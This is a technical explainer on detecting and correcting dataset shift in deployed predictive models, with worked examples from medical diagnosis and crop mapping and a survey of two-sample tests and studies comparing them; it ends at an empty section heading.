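# Detecting and correcting dataset shift in deployed models when target-site labels are scarce

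## Kinds of dataset shift, and what unlabelled data can reveal about them

A predictive model uses an input to guess a label, which is the correct answer for that case. For example, it might use a chest X-ray to guess whether a patient has pneumonia, or a season of satellite readings over a field to guess which crop the farmer grew. Developers fit the model to labelled cases from places called the source sites. Hospitals, ministries and aid organisations then run it at other places, the target sites, where the patients, instruments or farming may differ. Dataset shift is any difference between the source and the target in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

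Someone running a model at a target site usually has labelled source data and many unlabelled target inputs, since every scan or satellite pass adds more. They may also have a few dozen target labels, or none. Without target labels, any estimate of the model's accuracy at the site is label-free, meaning that it uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Label-free estimates can be good, but each depends on an assumption about how the two sites relate, and two reasonable assumptions can give very different estimates from the same data.

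### Why target labels are scarce

In medicine, labels are scarce mainly because they require money and expert time. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, attribute the shortage of labelled images largely to the cost of expert annotation and of the laboratory tests that confirm a diagnosis. Labels can also take years to arrive. One case study in Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, concerns a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, so a clinic that adopts such a model must wait two years for its first label. The labels that do arrive can be unrepresentative. Castro and colleagues point out that dermatologists send a patient for biopsy only if the skin lesion already looks suspicious, so biopsy results provide little information about lesions that looked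 harmless.

Crop labels have to be collected on the ground. For *Farm-Level, In-Season Crop Identification for India* (2025), surveyors walked to fields in seven states, identified the crop by eye and recorded the position with a phone. Many organisations that serve smallholders cannot afford to do this every year, according to *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026). Some governments keep registers of what farmers declare, but these have gaps. *PLANTEUR* (2026), a test dataset for tropical crop maps, draws on the French register, which is compulsory only for farmers who take part in the EU's common agricultural policy. The dataset omits coffee and vanilla for lack of samples. Switzerland has a national register, but *SwissCrop25* (2026) reports that no independent field inspections exist at that scale to verify the declarations.

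A small set of target labels may also come from unrepresentative fields. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* that survey teams label the fields they can see from the road and skip parcels that are small or hard to reach.

### Four kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for the label. Their joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

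p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). In the first form, p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the second, p(y) is the class proportions, such as how many patients are ill or how many fields hold maize, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within one class. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

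Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. In an example from Butler and colleagues, developers train a model on younger patients and a hospital then uses it on older ones. The mix of ages differs, but a patient of a given age with given readings has the same risk at both sites. In crop mapping, if survey teams label mostly large lowland parcels and the ministry maps the whole region, small and steep fields are more common in the map than in the training data. This is covariate shift if a field with given satellite readings is as likely to hold maize in the hills as in the valley.

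Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of a clinic's patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift also occurs when a crop model is moved to a district that grows far more sunflower and less wheat, provided that each crop looks the same from above as it did in the training district.

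Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now goes with different labels. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, which look for organ failure instead of inflammation, an identical patient record could carry one label before the change and another after it. Less visible causes include differing standards of care between centres and unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations (*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, 2026). In farming, differences in growing seasons can also cause concept shift. Réunion lies in the southern hemisphere, and *PLANTEUR* notes that its growing seasons are out of step with the imagery in the dataset. A field that is bare in June may mean one crop in northern France and a different one in Réunion.

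Describing acquisition shift requires a third variable. Castro and colleagues write z for the physical reality (the patient's anatomy, or by extension the actual field) and treat x as an imperfect measurement of it. Acquisition shift is a change in p(x | z), so the same kind of case produces a different record. Their example is a model trained on images from a 3-tesla research scanner and then used on images from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. A similar shift occurred in satellite data on 25 January 2022, when the European Space Agency began adding a constant to Sentinel-2 pixel values so that it could store negative reflectances. *EO-VAE* (2026) reports finding pixel values with and without the constant in a dataset whose makers believed they had removed it. Correcting the error made no statistically significant difference to that model's results, so a shift can be obvious in the data without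 doing measurable harm. A mapping team can also cause acquisition shift by accident. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, advise against changing data providers between training and use, because the companies that redistribute satellite imagery may process it differently from the agencies that produce it.

These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in class proportions normally changes p(y | x) too, so label shift is in effect a kind of concept shift in which p(x | y) stays the same. Acquisition shift is harder to classify. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count it as covariate shift because it alters how images look, but a hypothetical case in Butler and colleagues suggests otherwise. Two hospitals use different monitors, and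 investigators who see that the inputs differ reweight the training data, as one would for covariate shift. The model hardly improves because the same reading means different things at the two hospitals, and the right fix is to recalibrate the measurements. The Sentinel-2 constant has a similar effect, since the same stored number stands for a darker surface after the change.

Unlabelled target data only give p(x) at the target, so they cannot reveal shifts that leave p(x) unchanged. The new sepsis criteria, for example, did not alter any blood-pressure readings, so comparing inputs could not have detected the change, however large the sample.

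### One set of data, two accuracies

An example shows what happens when the inputs have visibly changed and no target labels are available. The model uses the result of one diagnostic test, predicting "ill" if it is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. The test is positive in 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and half the source population is ill.

Of 1,000 people at the source, 500 are ill, of whom 450 test positive and 50 negative. Of the 500 healthy people, 100 test positive and 400 negative. A positive result is therefore right for 450 of 550 people (82%), and 50 of the 450 people who test negative (11%) are ill. The model is wrong for 150 of the 1,000 people, an error rate of 15%.

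At the target site only 27% of people test positive.

Suppose first that this is label shift. The test still catches 90% of the ill and still misfires on 20% of the healthy, so the prevalence π (the share of people who are ill) has to satisfy

0.27 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

which gives 0.07 = 0.7π, or π = 10%. This is the two-class case of the equation with which Lipton and colleagues estimate class proportions. The error rate follows from the prevalence and the test's two fixed rates, a formula that *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives for each group of a population:

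error = π(1 − 0.9) + (1 − π) · 0.2 = 0.01 + 0.18 = 19%

Now suppose it is covariate shift. The chance of illness given the result stays fixed, at 82% after a positive and 11% after a negative. The prevalence is 0.27 × 0.818 + 0.73 × 0.111, or about 30%. The error rate is 0.27 × 0.182 + 0.73 × 0.111, or about 13%.

| Per 1,000 people at the target site | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
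| Test positive | 270 | 270 |
| Ill | 100 | 302 |
| Ill, test positive | 90 | 221 |
| Healthy, test positive | 180 | 49 |
| Ill, test negative | 10 | 81 |
| Model wrong | 190 (19%) | 130 (13%) |
| Positive result right | 33% | 82% |

The observed data are identical in both columns, but the model's error rises above the source's 15% in one and falls below it in the other. A clinic that treats everyone who tests positive would treat two healthy people for each ill one in the first case, and roughly one healthy person for every four or five ill ones in the second. If neither assumption holds, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%, because any number of the 270 positives could be ill and any number of the 730 negatives could be healthy.

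The example also distinguishes calibration from ranking, which the error rate does not separate. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies: of the people given an 82% chance of illness, about 82% are ill. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The test's AUC is 0.85 at the source. At the target, it is 0.83 under covariate shift and still 0.85 under label shift, because AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, which label shift does not change. Ranking is therefore nearly the same under either shift, but calibration is not. If the model still predicts 82% for every positive result, that probability is exactly right under covariate shift and far too high under label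 shift.

Unlabelled data provide only a limited test of these assumptions. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the same classes that the source contains, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) sets out. In the example, this means a positive rate between 20% and 90%. If only 10% of people at the new site tested positive, label shift could not fully explain the change. Covariate shift is compatible with any positive rate, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) states that observable data cannot directly test it. The 27% rate in the example is therefore consistent with both kinds of shift. A few labels would help distinguish them. If doctors checked the diagnosis in ten of the people who tested positive, they should find about three ill people under label shift and about eight under covariate shift.

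### What the theorems establish

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general form of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the analyst knows the exact joint distribution at the source and the exact distribution of inputs at the target, which is far more than anyone knows in practice. Their Proposition 1 states that, for an arbitrary classifier, this information and the analyst's assumptions about the shift identify the target accuracy if and only if they uniquely determine p(y | x) at the target.

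Estimating accuracy at the target site is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that site. An analyst who knows p(y | x) at the target can compute the error of any classifier. But if two different versions of p(y | x) both fit everything the analyst knows, the analyst can build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and class 1 wherever the first version makes it less likely. This classifier has a strictly higher error under the first version than under the second, and no further source data or unlabelled target data can show which error is the true one.

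Covariate shift and label shift both pass this test, under conditions. With covariate shift, every kind of input at the target must also occur at the source. With label shift, the classes must differ enough in their inputs for the mixture to have only one solution. Each assumption then selects one p(y | x), but usually not the same one, so no single method can be right under both. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with inputs from two overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, but a sign in the derivation is wrong, and the errors are equal if the classes are equally common at the source and the cut-off lies midway between the curves. Similarly, if the ill and the healthy were equally common at the source, a diagnostic test that erred 10% of the time on each group would have a 10% error under either assumption, whatever the target's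 positive rate. But if 18% of people at the target tested positive, a positive result would be right half the time under label shift and 90% of the time under covariate shift. Such exceptions do not contradict the proposition, which concerns arbitrary classifiers, but they show that estimating a particular model's accuracy can sometimes be safer than trusting its individual predictions.

The limit applies to every label-free method, including the one Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper. Their method, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores, and they state that it must fail on some shifts. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since proved a similar result for models that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess. They construct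 two target sites that agree in everything observable but require different sets. A label-free rule that is reliable for every class at both sites must return needlessly large sets at one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Older results concern learning a new model for the target site rather than measuring an existing one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied algorithms that choose a rule for the target using labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. They considered three assumptions: the inputs at the two sites have similar distributions, some single rule in the class under consideration has low error at both sites, and covariate shift holds. The first two assumptions together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In either of these insufficient cases, for any algorithm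 and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%, at least half the time.

Suppose points lie close together along a line and are numbered in order. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all of class 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones, all of class 1. The two input distributions are nearly the same, and covariate shift holds because no point occurs at both sites, so no point has two different labels. Yet a rule that fits the source perfectly can be wrong almost everywhere at the target.

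No hospital has data like this, so the theorem is not a forecast, but it does show how little covariate shift assumes. The assumption links the two sites only at inputs they share, and images or long patient records almost never repeat exactly. In practice, corrections rely mainly on a further, usually unstated assumption that similar inputs have similar labels. Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks that have the same labelled source data and the same target inputs, and differ only in the target's hidden labels. Giving more weight to source cases that resemble the target reduces the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task, and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

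### Choosing an assumption, and why sites mix them

When the data are consistent with both label shift and covariate shift, choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arise. The usual argument comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common each cause is. If the input causes the label, the mechanism is p(y | x), and a change in the inputs is no reason to expect p(y | x) to change, which supports covariate shift. The paper's example is predicting how a cell splices a gene from the genomic sequence, since the sequences vary between species while the splicing machinery stays much the same. If the label causes the input, the mechanism is p(x | y), which supports label shift. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the digit a person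 means to write causes the image, and the way people write a 7 does not depend on how common sevens are in the dataset.

Diagnosis from symptoms mostly resembles the handwritten-digit example, because diseases cause symptoms. Lipton and colleagues consider predicting pneumonia from a cough alone. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but it becomes much stronger evidence in an epidemic, even though pneumonia makes people cough just as before. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would keep the probability of pneumonia given a cough fixed and so underestimate the outbreak. The same reasoning favours the label-shift column of the table above if the disease causes the test result, as with a blood test for an infection. If x were instead a cause of the disease, such as exposure to asbestos, the covariate-shift column would be the more natural reading.

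The causal direction is not always obvious from the subject matter, and it can depend on who made the labels. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. For a photograph of a skin lesion, a biopsy result would stay the same, so the disease is the cause and the image the effect. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on the same photograph would change, because the dermatologist was looking at the image. Radiology reports fall in between, since the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests. Crop mapping can also involve both directions. The crop produces the reflectance that a satellite records, but if the model also uses elevation or rainfall, those inputs help determine what the farmer plants.

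The causal argument is a fairly good reason to prefer one assumption, but it can fail in ways that unlabelled data will not reveal. Schölkopf and colleagues set hidden common causes aside. Butler and colleagues note that if an unrecorded factor influences both the input and the label and is more common at one site, p(x), p(y) and p(y | x) can all change even though every underlying mechanism is the same. A disease may also appear differently in the anatomy of another population, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. The label shift assumption then fails even though the label still causes the input, and they see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about the form of the difference.

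Butler and colleagues judge that joint shifts, in which several factors change at once, are "more common than not in healthcare". The scanner example from Castro and colleagues is one. The research cohort with the 3-tesla machine consisted mainly of older patients, so moving to ordinary clinics changes the images, the patients' ages and the proportions of tumour types together.

Mixtures of shifts matter because each correction is specific to one kind of shift. If only prevalence has changed, the correction takes little more than adjusting the model's output probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can drastically worsen calibration if the images have changed instead. They also warn that a new scanner can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease.

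## Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test can show that the inputs have changed, and it requires no labels. The analyst takes one sample of inputs from the source and one from the target, then calculates how often two samples from a single distribution would differ by at least this much by chance. The test cannot distinguish a new scanner from a rise in disease.

### How a test works

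The reference sample should be source cases held out from training. Models tend to make more confident predictions on cases they were trained on, so a comparison with the training data could indicate a shift at a site where nothing has changed.

The analyst should also draw both samples the same way. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, ran several tests on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. One test raised an alarm in every window, including those where the team had introduced no change. They attribute this to two columns of identifiers, which differed between the samples because the team had taken the first rows of each table instead of a random selection. They have not yet rerun the test with matched samples to confirm this. A hospital could make a similar mistake by comparing a full year of source scans with one week in January.

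The next step is to choose a representation, which can be the raw inputs, the features a neural network computes from them, or the model's final outputs. A distance then measures, as a single number, how much the two samples differ in that representation.

The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if both samples come from the same distribution. A permutation test finds it by shuffling. The analyst pools the two samples, deals the cases at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again. Repeating this many times shows what distances arise by chance. If b of m shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, then

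p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The extra 1 stands for the real arrangement, which is as likely as any shuffled one if nothing has changed. Many analysts use b/m instead, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of a study that runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will get a p-value of zero, and those values will stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests. The number of shuffles limits how small p can be, so an analyst who tests 100 features and requires p ≤ 0.0005 for each needs at least 1,999 shuffles.

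The analyst raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen false-alarm rate α, usually 5%. A team that tests an unchanged site every week should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year, unless it adjusts for repeated testing. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

Shuffling cases individually treats them as independent. Pixels from one field or scans of one patient are not, so shuffling them separately underestimates how much samples differ by chance. Shuffling whole fields or whole patients avoids this.

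### Three ways to measure the difference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. Let F(z) be the share of cases whose value is at most z. The distance is the largest gap between the two sites' shares:

D = max over z of | F_source(z) − F_target(z) |

If 30% of source patients and 45% of target patients are aged 50 or under, D is at least 0.15. For reasonably large samples of n source and m target cases, the test detects a shift at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)), which is 0.19 with 100 cases from each site.

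Most inputs have many features, and testing 100 unchanged features at 5% each would produce about five false alarms. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below α, the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where K is the number of features. This works however the features are related, but it makes each test less sensitive. Per-feature tests also miss changes in how features vary together. For example, temperature and rainfall can each have the same distribution in two regions even if hot seasons are wet in one and dry in the other.

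Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once, using a similarity score for pairs of cases. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average k between source cases) + (average k between target cases) − 2 · (average k between a source case and a target case)

If the two distributions are the same, source cases resemble target cases as much as they resemble each other, and the terms cancel. With this similarity score, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The constant σ determines how close two cases must be to count as similar, and analysts often set it from the median distance between cases.

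MMD is slow because it uses every pair of cases, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million pairs. Pullu and colleagues avoided this with an approximation that turns each case into 200 random features and compares only the average of each feature between samples. The approximation took about 2.7 seconds for a window of about 2.75 million rows, while the exact method took 36 seconds on a subsample of 3,000.

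The classifier two-sample test trains a second model, the domain classifier, to tell source cases from target cases. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for two samples of equal size. The analyst marks source cases 0 and target cases 1, shuffles them together, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the sites do not differ, the classifier can only guess, and its number of correct answers on n held-out cases follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. If its true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

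Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the classifier is right 55% of the time and α is 5%. The test then has a power of about 26% with 100 held-out cases, 72% with 500 and 94% with 1,000. A larger training set would raise ε but leave fewer cases for the test itself, so the analyst has to balance the two.

The analyst can also get some indication of what has changed by looking at the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target.

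### Testing only the model's outputs

A deployed model already reduces each image or patient record to a few numbers. Black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced, runs the two-sample test on those outputs alone, so it needs no access to the model's internal workings.

They proved that under label shift the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of predicted classes have changed. This holds if every target class also occurs at the source and the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for cases of each true class) is invertible. For example, the diagnostic test from the previous section is positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, so with prevalence π the positive rate is 0.2 + 0.7π, which changes whenever π does. A test that was positive equally often in both groups would provide no information about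 prevalence.

In that example the positive rate was 55% at the source and 27% at the target. With 50 people from each site, a comparison of the two rates would detect the change a little over 80% of the time.

Lipton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits after removing some of the fives from the source data. With half the fives removed, a test on the model's outputs detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images. It did nearly as well as an ideal test with access to the true labels, and training the model for longer increased the output test's power.

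Outside label shift, two changes can cancel each other out in the model's outputs. Suppose half the patients are ill, and an imaging model flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, or 55% of all patients. If prevalence then rises to 70% and a poorer scanner lowers the detection rate among ill patients to 70%, the model still flags 55% of patients, but its error rate rises from 15% to 27%. Comparing full probability scores makes such cancellation less likely but does not rule it out.

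### Detection rates in experiments

The standard early comparison of detection methods is *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They altered test images from two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and counted how often different combinations of representation and test detected the change at α = 5%. The alterations included added noise, rotation and zoom, adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images of one class. For most alterations, they varied the strength and the share of images altered (10%, 50% or 100%). They repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

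The best method overall was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the model's class probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. Its average detection rate across all the shifts was 47% with 100 target images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The corresponding rates were 36%, 54% and 72% for the same test on raw pixels, 21%, 51% and 67% for a domain classifier, and 22%, 46% and 57% for a test on only the predicted class. The best MMD test, which used features from an untrained neural network, detected 43% with 100 images and 61% with 1,000, the largest sample it was run on.

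These averages conceal large differences between shifts. For the test on class probabilities, the detection rates were:

| Change to the target images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Heavy noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, translation and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
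| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Removing images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom, plus removal | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The low rates for class removal matter in practice because this is the only change in the table that affects class proportions alone. Each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so removing one entirely is still a modest shift. Lipton and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the shift changes the distribution of the model's outputs, but a test on a sample of ordinary size may still miss it.

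Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, ran a similar comparison on 130,486 retinal images from a Californian screening programme. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, and then simulated target sites that received only one group of patients or images from the original mix. They compared a domain classifier, an MMD test with a similarity score learned by a neural network, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the grading model's outputs. With 1,000 training images from each site, the first two had these detection rates:

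| Target site contains only | Test | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions | Classifier | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | Classifier | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | Classifier | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD | 9% | 12% | 18% |

The output test matched the classifier on the shift to patients with other conditions, reaching 100% with 100 images, but it was weaker on most other shifts. Only the classifier detected the shift to women reliably, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach 79%. Missing that shift would have done little harm to this model, which detected 66% of the cases needing referral in both sexes. About 50 test images were enough for the classifier and the output test to detect a shift to images too poor to interpret, which the source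 data did not contain.

Koch and colleagues found the domain classifier best, while Rabanser and colleagues found it poor in small samples. The amount of data partly explains the difference. Rabanser and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the target sample, so with 100 target images it had only 50 to learn from. In the retinal study the classifier had a separate training set, so a rate reported for 100 test images relied on 1,100 unlabelled images from the target site. But sample size can't fully explain the difference, because the output test still did better in Rabanser and colleagues' study at 10,000 images. The shifts also differed. Rotating a digit directly affects a digit classifier's outputs, whereas a change in the sex ratio of patients may hardly affect retinopathy grades. A new site with only a few dozen cases should probably start with the output test, which needs no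 target data for training, and add a domain classifier once it has collected a thousand or more.

### Current tools on aerial images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source libraries. They trained models to classify aerial scenes from one image collection and applied them to two others, keeping only the classes that the collections shared. The shift reduced the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections, and that of a larger model, ViT-B/16, from 99% to 91%.

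Two of the libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compare a window of new images with a reference set. Almansour and Tonguz tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and found that larger windows generally improved detection. With ResNet-18 features, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between the two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift in small windows. The ranking varied with the model and the target collection, so the best test here may not be the best elsewhere. The detection rates were also measured only on shifted windows, where a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. A mapping team should therefore first run its chosen test on windows of ordinary source images and count the false alarms.

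The third library, PyTorch-OOD, scores each image separately for how unusual it looks. It takes only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image but is much less accurate. The best method separated new images from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.77, and at a 95% true-positive rate, the six methods had false-positive rates between 83% and 88%. Scoring images separately works particularly badly when only the mix of patients has changed. As Koch and colleagues point out, if a site receives only one subgroup of the original patients, every image still looks ordinary.

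### What determines power

The size of the smaller sample limits what a test can detect. With 50 target cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold stays at about 0.19 even with an unlimited reference sample. *LOTTERY* (2026) proposes a test that learns from a large reference sample and needs only a few target cases.

The share of affected cases matters even more. If only a share δ of the target cases has changed, D shrinks in proportion to δ, so the sample must grow roughly as 1/δ². When Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments with added noise, the median p-value of the per-pixel test fell below 5% with 50 or more images when all were noisy, and with 200 or more when half were. When 10% were noisy, it fell below 5% only at 10,000 images. Scaling up from 50 by 1/δ² gives 200 and 5,000, but they tried no size between 1,000 and 10,000. The same limit applies to a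 domain classifier. If only 10% of target cases have changed, even the best possible classifier is right at most 55% of the time, because the other 90% look just like source cases.

Irrelevant features also reduce power. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) shifted one feature by a fixed amount and added more and more features that did not differ between the samples. The power of MMD fell as features were added, for every value of σ they tried. The unchanged features add to the distances between all cases and so obscure the one real difference. Some researchers had expected the test to work equally well in high dimensions because the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of features. The loss of power is a good reason to test a model's ten outputs instead of thousands of pixels.

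### Large samples and trivial changes

No two hospitals or districts are exactly alike, and large enough samples will reveal any fixed difference between them, however small, so with enough data the test will nearly always raise an alarm. With a million cases from each site, for example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is 0.002, so the test would almost certainly raise an alarm if 50.0% of patients were under 60 at one site and 50.3% at the other.

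Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples of the same digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not harm the digit classifier. To check whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labeling the target cases that a domain classifier ranks as most unlike the source and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

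An analyst can reduce alarms about trivial changes by reporting the distance alongside the p-value, or by setting the threshold from the variation between ordinary periods. Pullu and colleagues took the second approach with their approximate MMD test, setting the threshold just above the 99th percentile of distances in 29 windows where they had introduced no change. The test then raised alarms in about 3% of unchanged windows. It detected about 80% of changed windows in scenarios where they had altered 5 to 10% of the values in an artificial label column. It detected none when they altered less than 0.6% of the values, even though each window had millions of rows.

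### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Comparing inputs cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves their distribution unchanged, as the new sepsis criteria did. The features and predictions that a fixed model computes from those inputs also keep the same distribution, so every test described above raises an alarm exactly as often as it would at an unchanged site.

Pullu and colleagues also ran tests on five families of artificial data streams in which the rule linking inputs to labels changed but the inputs did not. Tests on one column at a time detected nothing in four families, and the alarms in the fifth came from a fault in the program that generated the data. MMD and other tests that combined several columns detected the change in all five, but those columns included the label. For routine monitoring, Pullu and colleagues recommend adding either the true outcome or the model's prediction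 to the tested columns. Only the outcome can reveal a pure concept shift, because the prediction depends solely on the inputs.

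## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any of their predictions. A two-sample test on the features correctly detected the change every time, although no patient would have received a different result. A test for change cannot establish that a shift is harmful, because a harmful shift must worsen a stated performance measure by more than a stated tolerance.

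### Detectable changes that do no harm

Badea and colleagues took two public neural-network classifiers, one trained on the CheXpert image collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR, and applied both to a third collection, ChestMNIST. They studied five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Each network reduces an image to 1,024 features. Its last layer multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to give a raw score, or logit, for each finding. Some changes to the features cancel out in these sums. If a score is 2a − b, for example, adding 1 to a and 2 to b leaves it the same. The team constructed changes that cancelled out in all 18 of each network's outputs and applied them at three strengths.

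They then ran approximate maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests on the features, compressed to 64 components, and on the five logits. The feature test flagged all six inert changes, and the logit test flagged none.

They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, using ten types of alteration (such as blur, rotation and covering the centre) at three strengths each. With 200 images per sample, the feature test raised an alarm for 97% of the 60 combinations of network and alteration, and the output test for 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised false alarms 3% to 7% of the time.

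The output test can also detect shifts that the feature test misses. In two further networks, the team shifted the logits while changing the features as little as possible. The output test detected the four largest of the six shifts, and the feature test detected none.

### Which signals predict harm

The study's main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent:

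Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A prediction of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the patient has the condition and 0.64 if not, so lower scores are better.

Badea and colleagues tested whether unlabelled signals could predict how much each alteration would worsen this score. They fitted the relation between signal and harm on nine types of alteration with one network, then predicted the harm from the tenth type with the other network. The baseline always predicted the average harm. In the table below, a value under 1 means the signal's predictions had a smaller average error than the baseline's. F1 combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

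| Signal | Brier score | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Change in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

MMD on features was the best signal for AUC and F1 but the worst for the Brier score, and the best signal for the Brier score was the worst for AUC and F1. This is partly because AUC measures only ranking. Adding the same amount to every patient's logit changes the average predicted probability and can worsen the Brier score without changing the AUC. A team therefore has to decide which performance measure it cares about before it chooses a signal to monitor.

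The first three signals in the table beat the baseline on the Brier score after correction for multiple comparisons. The AUC and F1 columns come from a later exploratory analysis and are less reliable. The two networks were also weak on the new images, with average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's preset minimum of 0.75. The two additional networks scored about 0.77 and gave the same result for inert changes, so that finding probably does not depend on weak models, though the ranking of signals might. All 30 alterations were artificial, and none changed how common a disease was or what a given image meant.

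### Monitoring the error rate as labels arrive

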